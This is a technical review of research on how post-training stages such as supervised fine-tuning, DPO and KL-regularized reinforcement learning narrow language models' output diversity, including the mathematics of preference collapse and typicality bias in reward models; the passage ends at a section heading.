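Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions in *Emulate or Estimate?*, using 59 Pew questions about the economy. The models either answered as individual Americans or estimated the public's answers directly. The table shows their average TV distance from the real survey:

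| Model | Individual answers, base | Individual answers, post-trained | Estimates, base | Estimates, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The post-trained models were much worse than the base models at answering as individuals, but two of the three were better at estimating. The base models' individual answers were still not very accurate, since assuming every option is equally popular would give a distance of 0.271. Base models shrank the differences between groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them.

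Current models can estimate group differences fairly well. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 estimated how demographic groups differed from national results in recent European surveys. They got the direction right for 79% to 83% of 382 differences, counting an estimate of no difference as half right. This is far better than GPT-6 Sol's results when it answered as individual Koreans. But the two studies used different models, countries and questions, and the European one left out differences small enough to be sampling noise, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from asking for an estimate instead of individual answers.

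If a model has learned that a minority view exists but never mentions it, the people who hold that view don't benefit. But because a model can omit views it has learned, a one-sided answer is poor evidence that the training data lacked other views.

### How the test affects the answer

Small changes to a question can change a model's apparent opinion. When Jang, Kim and Lee varied the order of the options, the phrasing and the placement of the personal description, GPT-4o's error on the Pew questions fell by 21%. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. A model's preference for an option's position in the list can also look like a balanced opinion. On a Korean question about housing, GPT-6 Sol chose one answer 49% of the time when it was not given an identity to adopt, close to the public's 53%. Since the order of the options was random, a model that always chose the first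 option would also give that answer about 50% of the time.

Results also depend on how researchers read a model's answer. Many studies use the probabilities a model assigns to the options' letters or numbers, which can reflect a preference for a particular position. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) examines cases in which these probabilities and the model's own estimate differ on a group's most likely answer. Grief-Albert and colleagues let models answer in their own words instead. They then needed another model to sort the answers into the survey's categories, and its decisions agreed only moderately with an expert's.

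Leaving out refusals and unusable answers can distort the results. When Chen and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for probabilities on the international survey, 85% of its replies were invalid, so the remaining 15% are weak evidence of how the model usually behaves. A model that refuses only questions about a particular minority could appear balanced if its refusals are excluded.

Describing someone by their identity may invite the stereotype that the test is meant to detect. A prompt that mentions only a person's race or disability implies that the trait is relevant to the answer, even when the question is about immigration or housing. Wang and colleagues tried descriptions without such traits, including one of a person with a cat named George. When the aim was only to get a wide range of responses, these descriptions produced at least as much variety as those based on race, gender, age or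 disability. A test for stereotyping should therefore include a version of each prompt that replaces the identity with an irrelevant detail, to show how much of the effect comes from describing a person at all.

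## Finding the training stage where variety is lost

Comparing a finished model's answers with people's can show that the model lacks variety, but not which training stage caused the loss. Some developers release a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model, after each stage. Researchers can give every checkpoint the same prompts, sample the same number of answers at the same temperature, and see after which stage the answers become more alike. Model families with such checkpoints include Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, according to *Represented but misread* (2026).

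The first step is the hardest to measure because a base model may continue a prompt instead of answering it, so some of its apparent variety is only a failure to answer. Responses from different stages can also differ in length, so *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026), a design for testing Olmo 2, gives every stage's responses the same number of bytes. A late stage may look harmless only because an earlier one left little variety to remove. Apertus 1.5 could help test this because its reinforcement learning comes before its preference tuning, the reverse of the usual order.

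### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues studied three lines of training that start from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model. The Think line trains the model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct line trains it to answer directly. Both use supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), a kind of preference tuning that needs no separate reward model, and finally reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

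The researchers tested 13 checkpoints on 15 tasks, including summarization, programming, mathematics, story writing and questions about contested values. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.6, removed any written reasoning, and measured how varied the answers were using wording, embedding distance, logical contradiction and the Vendi score. The table shows the average change in embedding distance at each training stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance.

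| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | (skipped) | (skipped) | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct ended with about the same variety but lost it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference in timing to the training data. The Think line's fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by two "teacher" models, while the Instruct line's 2.2 million examples came from more sources. If two teachers answer in similar ways, a model that imitates them learns a narrow range of answers.

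The Instruct figure of −38 reflects two rounds of fine-tuning, because that line started from the fine-tuned Think model. The first round left the Think model with 38% of the base model's variety, and the second raised this to 62%. Imitating broader data therefore seems to have restored some variety. But the new data also left out written reasoning and added examples of using software tools, so the number of teachers may not explain the increase. A cleaner test would train one base model on the same prompts and change only the number of teachers.

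The 78% fall on prompts about contested values came from testing the Think line on a dataset called PRISM. Almost all of it happened at supervised fine-tuning, and Karouzos and colleagues argue that two teachers cannot represent the range of perspectives such questions require. However, the Instruct line also finished 78% below the base model on PRISM, so its broader data made no lasting difference there. The result is strong evidence of lost variety, but the researchers note that they cannot tell from their measures which perspectives disappeared.

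RL-Zero kept its variety partly because it changed the base model little. A language model judge rated RL-Zero's stories better than the base model's only about half the time, compared with 97% for the finished Think and Instruct models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the RL-Zero models got 50% to 61% right on the first attempt, compared with 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers

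Some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes, and losing those is an improvement. On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured the distance among all of a model's answers and then among the correct ones alone. The share of the loss that reflects real narrowing is

fall in distance among correct answers / fall in distance among all answers

For the Think line on GSM8K, the distance among all answers fell by 0.121, from 0.172 to 0.051. Among correct answers, it fell by 0.085, from 0.135 to 0.050. Narrowing among correct answers therefore accounts for 70% of the total drop (0.085/0.121), and the other 30% came from making fewer mistakes.

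The paper puts this share at 83% for following precise instructions, 57% to 64% for mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% for two sets of programming problems. Its published averages imply somewhat higher figures for the Think line, including 65% instead of 38% for the first programming set, so the ranking of the tasks is more reliable than the percentages. The lowest figure may also be too low, because the calculation uses only problems with at least two correct answers. The base model solved few of the problems in that set, and those that qualified were probably easy, with little room for variety.

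People can often get a better answer by sampling a model many times and taking the most common result, but this helps less when narrowing has made the samples nearly identical. On algebra problems, one RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning turned off were each right about 49% of the time on the first attempt, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for the RL-Zero model and by 7 for the Think model.

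Stories and questions about values have no answer key, so this method can't separate better quality from narrowing in the tasks where variety matters most.

### Why wording and meaning can move apart

As noted earlier, the wording of Olmo 3's stories grew more varied as their meaning narrowed, and this happened in both the Think and Instruct lines. It can happen because wording and meaning are nearly independent. "Time is a river that carries us along" and "The hours flow past like a stream" express the same idea with almost no words in common, while "The father forgave the son" and "The son forgave the father" use the same words to describe different events. Someone comparing two answers that make the same point has little reason to prefer either phrasing, so training can settle on one point and leave many ways to express it.

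Part of the increase may come from the measure, which counts distinct sequences of words across all 16 answers. A base model that repeats itself within a single story therefore also gets a low score. When Karouzos and colleagues raised the base model's temperature from 0.6 to 1, which tends to reduce such repetition, its score for wording on story prompts rose from 0.23 to 0.36, still far below the finished Think model's 0.80.

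### Supervised fine-tuning or preference tuning

Most other checkpoint comparisons also find the largest loss of variety at supervised fine-tuning. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked models for one-word replies to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", and compared each checkpoint's replies with the most common ones among 105 models from more than 20 developers. The base version of Olmo 3.1, with 32 billion parameters, gave the most common answer 23% of the time. The share was 54% after supervised fine-tuning, 58% after DPO and 57% after reinforcement learning. The average entropy of the base model's answers was equivalent to choosing evenly among about 9 answers per prompt. That number fell to 2.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 2.1 by the end of training.

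Some of that first step comes from the model learning to answer at all, so Parikh also examined the probabilities the base models gave to the most popular answers in each category. The base models already ranked the most popular answer first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the 32-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning did not change this ranking but gave the top answer a larger share of the probability.

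Fortier and colleagues found that four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters were already repetitive after supervised fine-tuning, and that later stages added only a little more repetition. Largely the same prompts produced the most uniform answers at each stage. But they left base models out of this comparison, so it cannot show how much supervised fine-tuning contributed.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) instead calls DPO the main cause of the lost variety. It tested Zephyr, a model tuned from Mistral 7B, by sorting ten answers to each of 200 questions into groups at each training stage. The average number of groups fell from 9.28 to 8.63 after supervised fine-tuning and to 8.01 after DPO, so the two stages contributed about equally. DPO did more to make all ten answers fall into one group, but this still happened for only 4% of questions. The sorting relied on shared words, so it would have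 put answers that expressed the same idea in different words into separate groups.

Preference tuning seems to matter more for how similar different models are to one another. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* compared Olmo 3 with Tülu 3, another family with released checkpoints. The average embedding distance between the two models' answers fell by about a third at DPO, from 0.252 to 0.172, and then slightly more at reinforcement learning, to 0.164.

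### Predictable writers and their taste as judges

Developers often use language models to grade other models' writing. If post-training makes a model write predictably, it might also make the model reward predictable writing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested this with seven checkpoints of Olmo 2 and Zephyr, both at 7 billion parameters.

Each Olmo 2 and Zephyr checkpoint wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts. The researchers then ran every story through the other family's base model and averaged −ln(p) over its tokens, where p is the probability the base model gave to the token that came next. A lower average means a more predictable story. Stories from the later checkpoints scored lower than those from the base checkpoints, by 7% to 9% for Olmo 2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr. Nearly all of the drop occurred during supervised fine-tuning.

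The same checkpoints also judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family. Nik Khah and Bahreini estimated how much a judge's choice depended on predictability when the stories were equally long. When the judges were asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base version's by as much as one percentage point.

With ten prompts, the study cannot rule out a larger change. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the change is 2.7 percentage points for an average pair of stories and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in predictability. Olmo 2's base model already favored the predictable story by about 2.6 points, so training could have doubled that preference without the study detecting it. Every pair also compared a story from an earlier checkpoint with one from a later checkpoint, so a growing preference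 for later, more polished stories could be hard to distinguish from a changing preference for predictability.

Changing "better" to "more creative" in the question caused a more obvious problem. Both base models usually chose an intact story over the same words in random order, but none of the trained judges did so reliably. Zephyr's fine-tuned checkpoint chose the scrambled version 87% of the time. In these small models, the wording of the question was a bigger problem than a hidden preference for predictable stories.

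### What a higher temperature changes

Raising the temperature is the simplest way to seek more variety without retraining. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives the formula. If p(x) is the model's probability for token x, the probability at temperature T is

p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T)

where the sum covers every possible token y. Above a temperature of 1, unlikely tokens gain probability relative to likely ones, and as T grows, all tokens approach equal probability.

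The formula doesn't distinguish an unusual idea from a mistake. Suppose a model is completing "Time is a" and gives "river" a probability of 90% and "thief" 9%, then splits the remaining 1% equally among 10,000 words that make no sense there. At a temperature of 1.5, "river" falls to 44%, but "thief" barely rises, to 9.4%. The senseless words together rise from 1% to 47%. Each is very unlikely, but there are so many that they take nearly all the probability that "river" loses.

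Real models show a milder version of this. *Before and After Temperature* (2026) measured the probability of choosing a plausible token, meaning one of the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability before the temperature adjustment. This probability fell from 98.2% at a temperature of 0.8 to 86.8% at 1.5. If each choice were independent, a 20-token sentence would contain at least one token from outside this group 30% of the time at 0.8 and 94% at 1.5. Many such tokens are harmless, but a story has to stay consistent with all of them.

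*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) counts text as novel only if it is both original and good. Raising the temperature of an older Olmo model first increased novelty and then reduced it as quality fell, with the turning point varying by task. Nik Khah and Bahreini raised Zephyr's temperature from 1 to 1.3 and rated the coherence of four stories from each setting on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which setting had produced each story. The stories written at 1.3 scored 2, 3, 4 and 4, while those written at 1 all scored 5. In the story that scored 2, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries.

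Not every study finds this trade-off. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) found no clear relationship between temperature and "convergent creativity", or how well a response fits its task. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026), novelty stayed fairly flat as temperature rose for several heavily tuned models, including Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tuning may have left the alternatives with too little probability for temperature to matter, as with GPT-4o's failure to choose evenly among five numbers. The setting may also have had no effect on sampling. When Parikh requested a temperature of 0, 47 of the 105 models gave answers as varied as before.

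### Whether prompts can bring the variety back

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss lies in the model's weights and that changes at the time of use are not enough to repair it. Their main evidence is that turning off the Think model's written reasoning did not restore variety. On PRISM, the distance between answers rose only from 0.091 to 0.102, compared with 0.408 for the base model.

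The paper's figures show that variety largely recovered in summaries of one set of news articles, contrary to its claim that variety did not recover on any task. The distance rose from 0.091 to 0.220, compared with the base model's 0.279. Quality fell at the same time, with the share of summaries that a judge preferred to a reference summary dropping from 98% to 50%. The researchers did not try prompts that ask for varied answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about what prompting can do.

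Fortier and colleagues showed that a prompt alone can narrow a model's output. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B gave varied metaphors when asked to complete a sentence beginning "time is". When they put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the request, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river. The weights were the same in both cases, so the base model must already have learned a strong preference that appears when it writes like an assistant.

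They also argue that supervised fine-tuning can reveal or amplify such preferences but not introduce new ones. In their experiment, a single training example that compared time to a sandwich had no visible effect, and the model still compared time to a river most often. But five to seven copies of an implausible example were enough for the model to learn it, and real fine-tuning uses millions of examples. Parikh's results include an apparent counterexample. When asked to pick any word, the Olmo 3.1 base model never said "serendipity" in 199 attempts, but after supervised fine-tuning the word became the most common answer, at 14%.

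*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two positions. The researchers asked the models for random choices, such as a digit or a dice roll, in 100 phrasings. The base versions of Olmo 2 and Tülu 3 favored different answers depending on the phrasing. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly every phrasing gave the same pattern of answers, which closely matched one that a single phrasing had produced in the base model. DPO and reinforcement learning then generally concentrated the answers further. On this account, fine-tuning selects one of the base model's many behaviors and makes the prompt matter less. The preference already existed, as Fortier and colleagues argue, but changes to the weights make the alternatives harder to reach.

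Tests of prompts on finished models fit this account. When Schaeffer and colleagues prompted for more varied metaphors, the texts changed more clearly than the number of ideas did. When Parikh asked 44 models for an "unusual fruit" instead of a fruit, the number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but 44% of the answers were durian, and the top three fruits made up 84%. Nik Khah and Bahreini asked Zephyr for stories it would give less than a 10% probability, and only 11 of the 29 stories were less predictable than its ordinary ones.

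Even a loss of variety in the weights need not be permanent, since the Instruct line's fine-tuning restored much of the variety that the Think line had lost. To measure how much variety prompting can restore, researchers could use the same prompts to ask every checkpoint for varied answers, then count only the distinct ideas that meet a fixed standard of quality. If the finished model produced as many as the base model, prompting could still recover the variety.

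### What small models can show

Karouzos and colleagues studied only models with about 7 billion parameters, as did Nik Khah and Bahreini. These models are much weaker than current commercial systems. A small base model makes many mistakes, so removing errors probably accounts for more of its lost variety than it would in a larger model. Small models also write weaker stories, which may become incoherent at temperatures where a stronger model's stories would not.

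Larger models may lose more variety. After supervised fine-tuning, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model in Parikh's study gave the most common answer 54% of the time, compared with 37% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety more than any other stage in both models, which is some reason to expect the same pattern at larger sizes. But Parikh's evidence about training stages comes from open models, and he extends it to the leading commercial systems only by analogy.

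## How preference tuning turns a majority answer into the only answer

Comparing checkpoints shows when variety disappears, and the mathematics of preference tuning partly explains why. Training with a reward and a KL penalty has a known optimal solution, so researchers can calculate how often a perfectly tuned model would give the answer most people prefer instead of the alternative.

### The best possible tuned model

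Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) the probability after tuning, and r(y) the reward for that answer. Training maximizes the average reward minus β × KL(π, π₀). The best possible result is

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the identity behind this result. Taking the logarithm of the formula and rearranging it gives r(y) = β ln[π*(y)/π₀(y)] + β ln Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the quantity that training maximizes into

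β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The first term is the same for every tuned model. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*.

In the example of a hundred people in distress, always giving advice scored as well as keeping the 60/30/10 mix when β was about 0.27. At that β, the formula gives a third policy that scores higher than both by giving advice 84% of the time, listening 14% and leaving the person alone 2%.

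### A preference of 70 to 30

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, worked out what the formula implies for majority and minority preferences. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is preference tuning with a reward model.) Suppose people prefer apples to oranges 70% of the time. Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula,

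probability of choosing A over B = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

To reproduce the 70%, the score for apples has to exceed the score for oranges by ln(70/30), or 0.85. Dividing the tuned model's probability for apples by its probability for oranges removes Z and leaves

tuned odds = starting odds × (preference odds)^(1/β)

If the starting model outputs the two fruits equally often and β is 1, the tuned odds are 70 to 30, which matches the preference. If the starting model already outputs apples 80% of the time and β is still 1, the odds are 4 × 2.33 = 9.3, so the tuned model outputs apples about 90% of the time. Lowering β to 0.1 raises the preference odds to the tenth power, so a model that starts with even odds ends up at about 4,800 to 1.

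The table shows how often the tuned model says apples:

| Starting share for apples | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 80% | 90% | 96% | 99.99% |
| 20% | 37% | 58% | 99.92% |

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*, in which the minority's preference practically vanishes from the model's answers. The last row shows that a strong KL penalty preserves the starting model's leanings, whether or not they favor the minority. At β = 1, a model that initially strongly favored oranges still names them more often than apples. When β is small, the majority's answer dominates for almost any starting model.

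*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every answer the starting model could give keeps a probability above zero. But the proof only rules out a probability of exactly zero. At odds of 4,800 to 1, a user would have to ask thousands of times to expect one recommendation of oranges.

The effect of β also depends on the scale of the scores, so a small β does not always cause collapse. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Xiao and colleagues point out that reward models often overfit their training data and so exaggerate preferences. If a reward model doubled the true gap between apples and oranges, developers would need a β of 2 to recover the 70/30 split from an even start. Readers therefore can't learn much from the β in a technical report unless the report also describes how the developers scaled the rewards.

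### Why a perfect reward model does not help

Preference tuning can reduce variety even with a perfect reward model, though many researchers attribute the loss to reward models that capture human preferences badly. In the calculation above, the reward model's scores reproduce the 70/30 split exactly, and the tuned model can still output "apples" 99.98% of the time.

Preference tuning treats scores as amounts to maximize, not as proportions to reproduce. Without a penalty, even a 51/49 preference leads the model to give only the majority answer, because giving the other answer any probability lowers the average reward. With a penalty weight (β) of 0.01 and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, the same preference produces a 98/2 split. More comparisons would give a more accurate estimate of the gap but would not change how training uses it.

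Xiao and colleagues note that stopping training early does not solve the problem, because the model stays closer to its starting point but the training goal is still wrong. They also show that replacing the KL divergence with another measure of the same general kind does not remove the starting model's bias. With most of these measures, the tuned model would miss the 70/30 split even if it started at 50/50 with β = 1.

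Matching the 70/30 split may not be the right goal. As with the people in distress, a model that cannot tell who wants what satisfies more people by always giving the majority answer than by matching the proportions. Collapse can therefore raise average satisfaction, though only the people who want oranges are worse off.

Xiao and colleagues' experiments give only limited evidence that such people lose out in practice. For each prompt, they generated two responses and compared their probabilities under two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The starting models often gave one response nearly all the probability, while the reward models' preferences were more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length is partly responsible. Ten extra tokens, each with a probability of one half, make a response about a thousand times less likely than a shorter one, even if both recommend the same fruit.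 To show that a viewpoint has disappeared, researchers would have to add up the probabilities of all the responses that express it.

Most of the imbalance also seems to have existed before tuning. At β = 1, the reported KL divergence between the tuned and starting versions of Llama-2-7B was only 0.01. The experiments therefore better illustrate how tuning passes on an existing imbalance than how a small β creates one.

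### Raters who favor typical answers

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the scores reflect both what people want and typicality bias, the raters' taste for familiar wording. They base this on psychological research that found people come to like things they have encountered before and judge statements to be more truthful when they are easy to process.

Their model of the reward is

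r(y) = true quality of y + α ln π₀(y)

plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to a prompt and so does not affect the comparison. The base model's probability, π₀(y), stands in for typicality because training on a huge body of text teaches the model which wording is common. A positive α means that raters reward typical text for being typical.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which human raters scored each answer for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. Within these pairs, the answer with the higher average log-probability per token tended to get the higher helpfulness score. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, with a standard error of 0.07 in both cases.

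This is a moderate effect. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival would win about 59% of the time, instead of 50%. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, α fell slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49.

They also tested five smaller base models on four other preference datasets, and the models assigned the preferred answer a higher probability 54% to 62% of the time. This evidence is weaker because most of those datasets do not rate correctness separately, so the preferred answers may have been more accurate. GPT-4 made the judgments in one of the datasets, so that dataset does not directly measure people's taste.

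### How a small bias sharpens the distribution

Substituting this reward into the formula for the best tuned model gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp(true quality of y / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". If several answers have the same true quality, the second factor is the same for all of them, and tuning raises their starting probabilities to the power γ. This has the same effect as sampling at a temperature of 1/γ.

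For example, suppose two equally good answers start at 60% and 40%. Without typicality bias, γ is 1 and the split stays at 60/40 whatever the value of β. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 1.5^6.7, or about 15, for a split of about 94/6. At β = 1, the split would be only 65/35. Typicality bias favors the answer that was already more likely, and a weaker KL penalty makes the shift larger.

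These numbers do not predict what any real system would do, because the formula requires the log-probability of the whole answer and Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average per token. If every answer is 100 tokens long, a reward of 0.57 per unit of average log-probability equals 0.0057 per unit of total log-probability. With β = 0.1, γ is then about 1.06, and a 60/40 split becomes about 61/39. The same estimate can therefore imply a drastic loss of variety or almost none, depending on how it is converted.

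The formula also uses π₀ both to measure typicality and as the reference for the KL penalty. Zhang and colleagues' test measured typicality with a base model, but in practice the KL penalty is usually computed relative to the supervised fine-tuned model, which may already favor different answers than the base model does.

### Testing the typicality argument

The argument is strongest for requests such as jokes and stories, where many answers may be about equally good, because a small difference in true quality can outweigh typicality. In the 60/40 example with γ = 6.7, a quality advantage of 0.27 for the rarer answer would make the two equally common after tuning. By the Bradley–Terry formula, people would choose an answer with that advantage 57% of the time if both were equally typical. Zhang and colleagues say that an approximate tie in quality is enough for their argument, but the tie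 has to be fairly close when β is small.

Typicality may also be a proxy for aspects of quality that the correctness ratings did not measure. Two correct answers can differ in clarity, completeness or grammar, and clumsy sentences are less probable and less helpful. But Nik Khah and Bahreini cite evidence that the quality of generated text falls when it is either very predictable or very improbable.

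Some of α could be a preference for length if raters like longer answers. The opening tokens of a text are usually the hardest to predict, so longer answers tend to have a higher average probability per token. Zhang and colleagues' test on equally correct pairs did not adjust for length.

A stronger test would be to tune two copies of a model, one on ordinary comparisons and the other on a selection in which typical and unusual answers win equally often, with both sets matched for length and rated quality. If typicality bias causes much of the narrowing, the second copy should keep more variety than the first.

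Nik Khah and Bahreini's small models offer a rough check of the theory, since tuning on typicality-biased preferences should make a model's writing more predictable to a base model. But the increase in predictability described earlier came almost entirely from supervised fine-tuning, before the models had learned from any comparisons. Preference tuning then made the stories slightly less predictable to the other family's base model, but considerably more predictable to the family's own fully trained model. Preference tuning had moved the writing toward each family's own style rather than toward text that is predictable to any base model.

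Repetition can also come from the examples a model imitates. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced a cliché of AI-written fiction involving the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. But imitation does not always narrow a model's output. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), models varied too little on some datasets and too much on others, and fine-tuning could bring them closer to the desired variety in both cases.

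Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning can each narrow a model's answers, and their effects can compound. If supervised fine-tuning turns a 60/40 split into 80/20, preference tuning starts from 80/20, as in the second row of the apples-and-oranges table.

### When the goal itself favors few answers

A common explanation for lost variety is that preference tuning usually uses a reverse KL divergence penalty, which averages over the tuned model's own outputs. When a model is fitted to a target distribution, reverse KL heavily penalizes answers that the target makes very unlikely, but gives a much smaller penalty for leaving out good answers. Researchers call it "mode-seeking" because the fitted model may settle on one cluster of good answers. Forward KL swaps the two distributions and averages over the target's outputs, and a model fitted with it tends to cover all the clusters.

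*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that this intuition does not carry over to training with a reward, where the choice of penalty also changes the target. With common settings, the target concentrates on a few answers under either penalty, so a model that matched it perfectly would still lack variety.

One reason preference tuning can turn a majority answer into the only answer is the exponential in the formula for the optimal policy, π*. With a β of 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Replacing the penalty for distance from a starting model with a reward for randomness does not fix this problem.

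The other reason applies to answers with equal rewards, which are common when a computer marks answers right or wrong. Suppose a math problem has two valid solutions, and the starting model gives one 99 times as often as the other. Both earn a reward of 1, so lowering β makes wrong answers rarer but leaves the ratio between the two solutions at 99 to 1.

In this second case, the correct answers keep their original proportions, so GX-Chen and colleagues describe a failure to restore variety more than a loss of it. That fits the RL-Zero models in the previous section, which kept 93% of their variety after training on checkable tasks, although those models had also changed little overall.

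Other researchers still consider the direction of the divergence important. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the narrowing of reasoning models to reverse KL, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that choosing a better divergence can preserve variety. They are trying to explain why reinforcement learning often makes a model more accurate on its first attempt but less likely to find a correct answer when given many attempts.

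Both sides could be right, because GX-Chen and colleagues' central claim is about the target of training, which real models may be unable to reach. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines that situation for answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose the starting model gives 100 correct answers equally often and makes a mistake 1% of the time. The ideal tuned model would keep all 100 and stop making mistakes, but suppose this model can stop only by always giving the same correct answer. Keeping the variety gets an average reward of 0.99 with no penalty. Giving one answer gets a reward of 1 but has a penalty of β × ln(100/0.99), or about 4.6β, so it scores higher when β is below about 0.002. A weak penalty can therefore cause a collapse that the formula for π* does not predict, even among answers with equal rewards. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction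 and does not show how often it happens in real training.

### Expected return without a penalty

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, locate the cause in the most basic part of the objective, the average reward, which researchers also call the expected return. They study a simplified model that chooses among a fixed set of answers, with a separate adjustable score for each. As training proceeds, the probabilities of answers i and j change according to

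rate of change of ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. Because each advantage is multiplied by the answer's own probability, common answers receive larger updates than equally good rare ones.

Suppose a model gives two good answers 50% and 40% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The average reward is 0.9, so each good answer has an advantage of 0.1. The update is 0.05 for the first good answer and 0.04 for the second, so the first answer's lead grows. By the time the bad answer has fallen to 0.1%, the good answers are at about 73% and 27%.

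In Sinha and colleagues' own equation, if every answer gets the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities do not change. This contradicts their stronger claim that collapse is unavoidable even when all rewards are equal. Probability drifts between equally good answers only while there is at least one worse answer, and the drift slows as the worse answer becomes less likely.

In one experiment, a program moved around a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarded regions. A standard reinforcement learning method put most of its probability on one region, despite a bonus for exploration. A language model is much more complicated than the grid or the equation, because adjusting it to favor one answer also changes the probabilities of many others.

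The result seems to conflict with GX-Chen and colleagues' finding that equally good answers keep their starting ratio, but that finding depends on a KL penalty. The penalty leaves only one best distribution, so training that reaches it always ends with those answers in their starting ratio. Without a penalty, any mixture of the best answers earns the maximum reward, and the course of training determines which mixture the model ends up with. Sinha and colleagues say that their equation also holds with a KL penalty, but only as long as the objective remains expected return, and adding a penalty changes the objective.

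In practice, the penalty may be weaker than a model's developers intended. Training programs cannot calculate the KL divergence exactly for long texts, so they estimate it from samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of using two common estimates. When the model learns from its own latest outputs, only one of the four pushes it, on average, in the direction that the true penalty requires. Another exerts no push on average, so training with it should resemble training with β set to zero. GRPO, a widely used training method, relies on a third, which was stable in their experiments but does not optimize the intended objective. A developer who sets β to 0.1 may therefore not get the result that the formula for π* predicts. If the developer uses the version that exerts no average push, Sinha and colleagues' equation may describe the training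 better.

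## What one reward model does with people who disagree

A 70/30 split between apples and oranges can mean that 70% of people always want apples and 30% always want oranges, or that everyone wants apples 70% of the time. A reward model cannot distinguish these cases, because developers pool the comparisons and its input does not show who made each one. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input.

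The rater's identity matters most, but passing mistakes and the instructions the rater followed also affect which response they choose. In one dataset, raters were asked to pick the more helpful response in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model on the mixture and tested it with prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. This model scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons.

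### Ranking by Borda count

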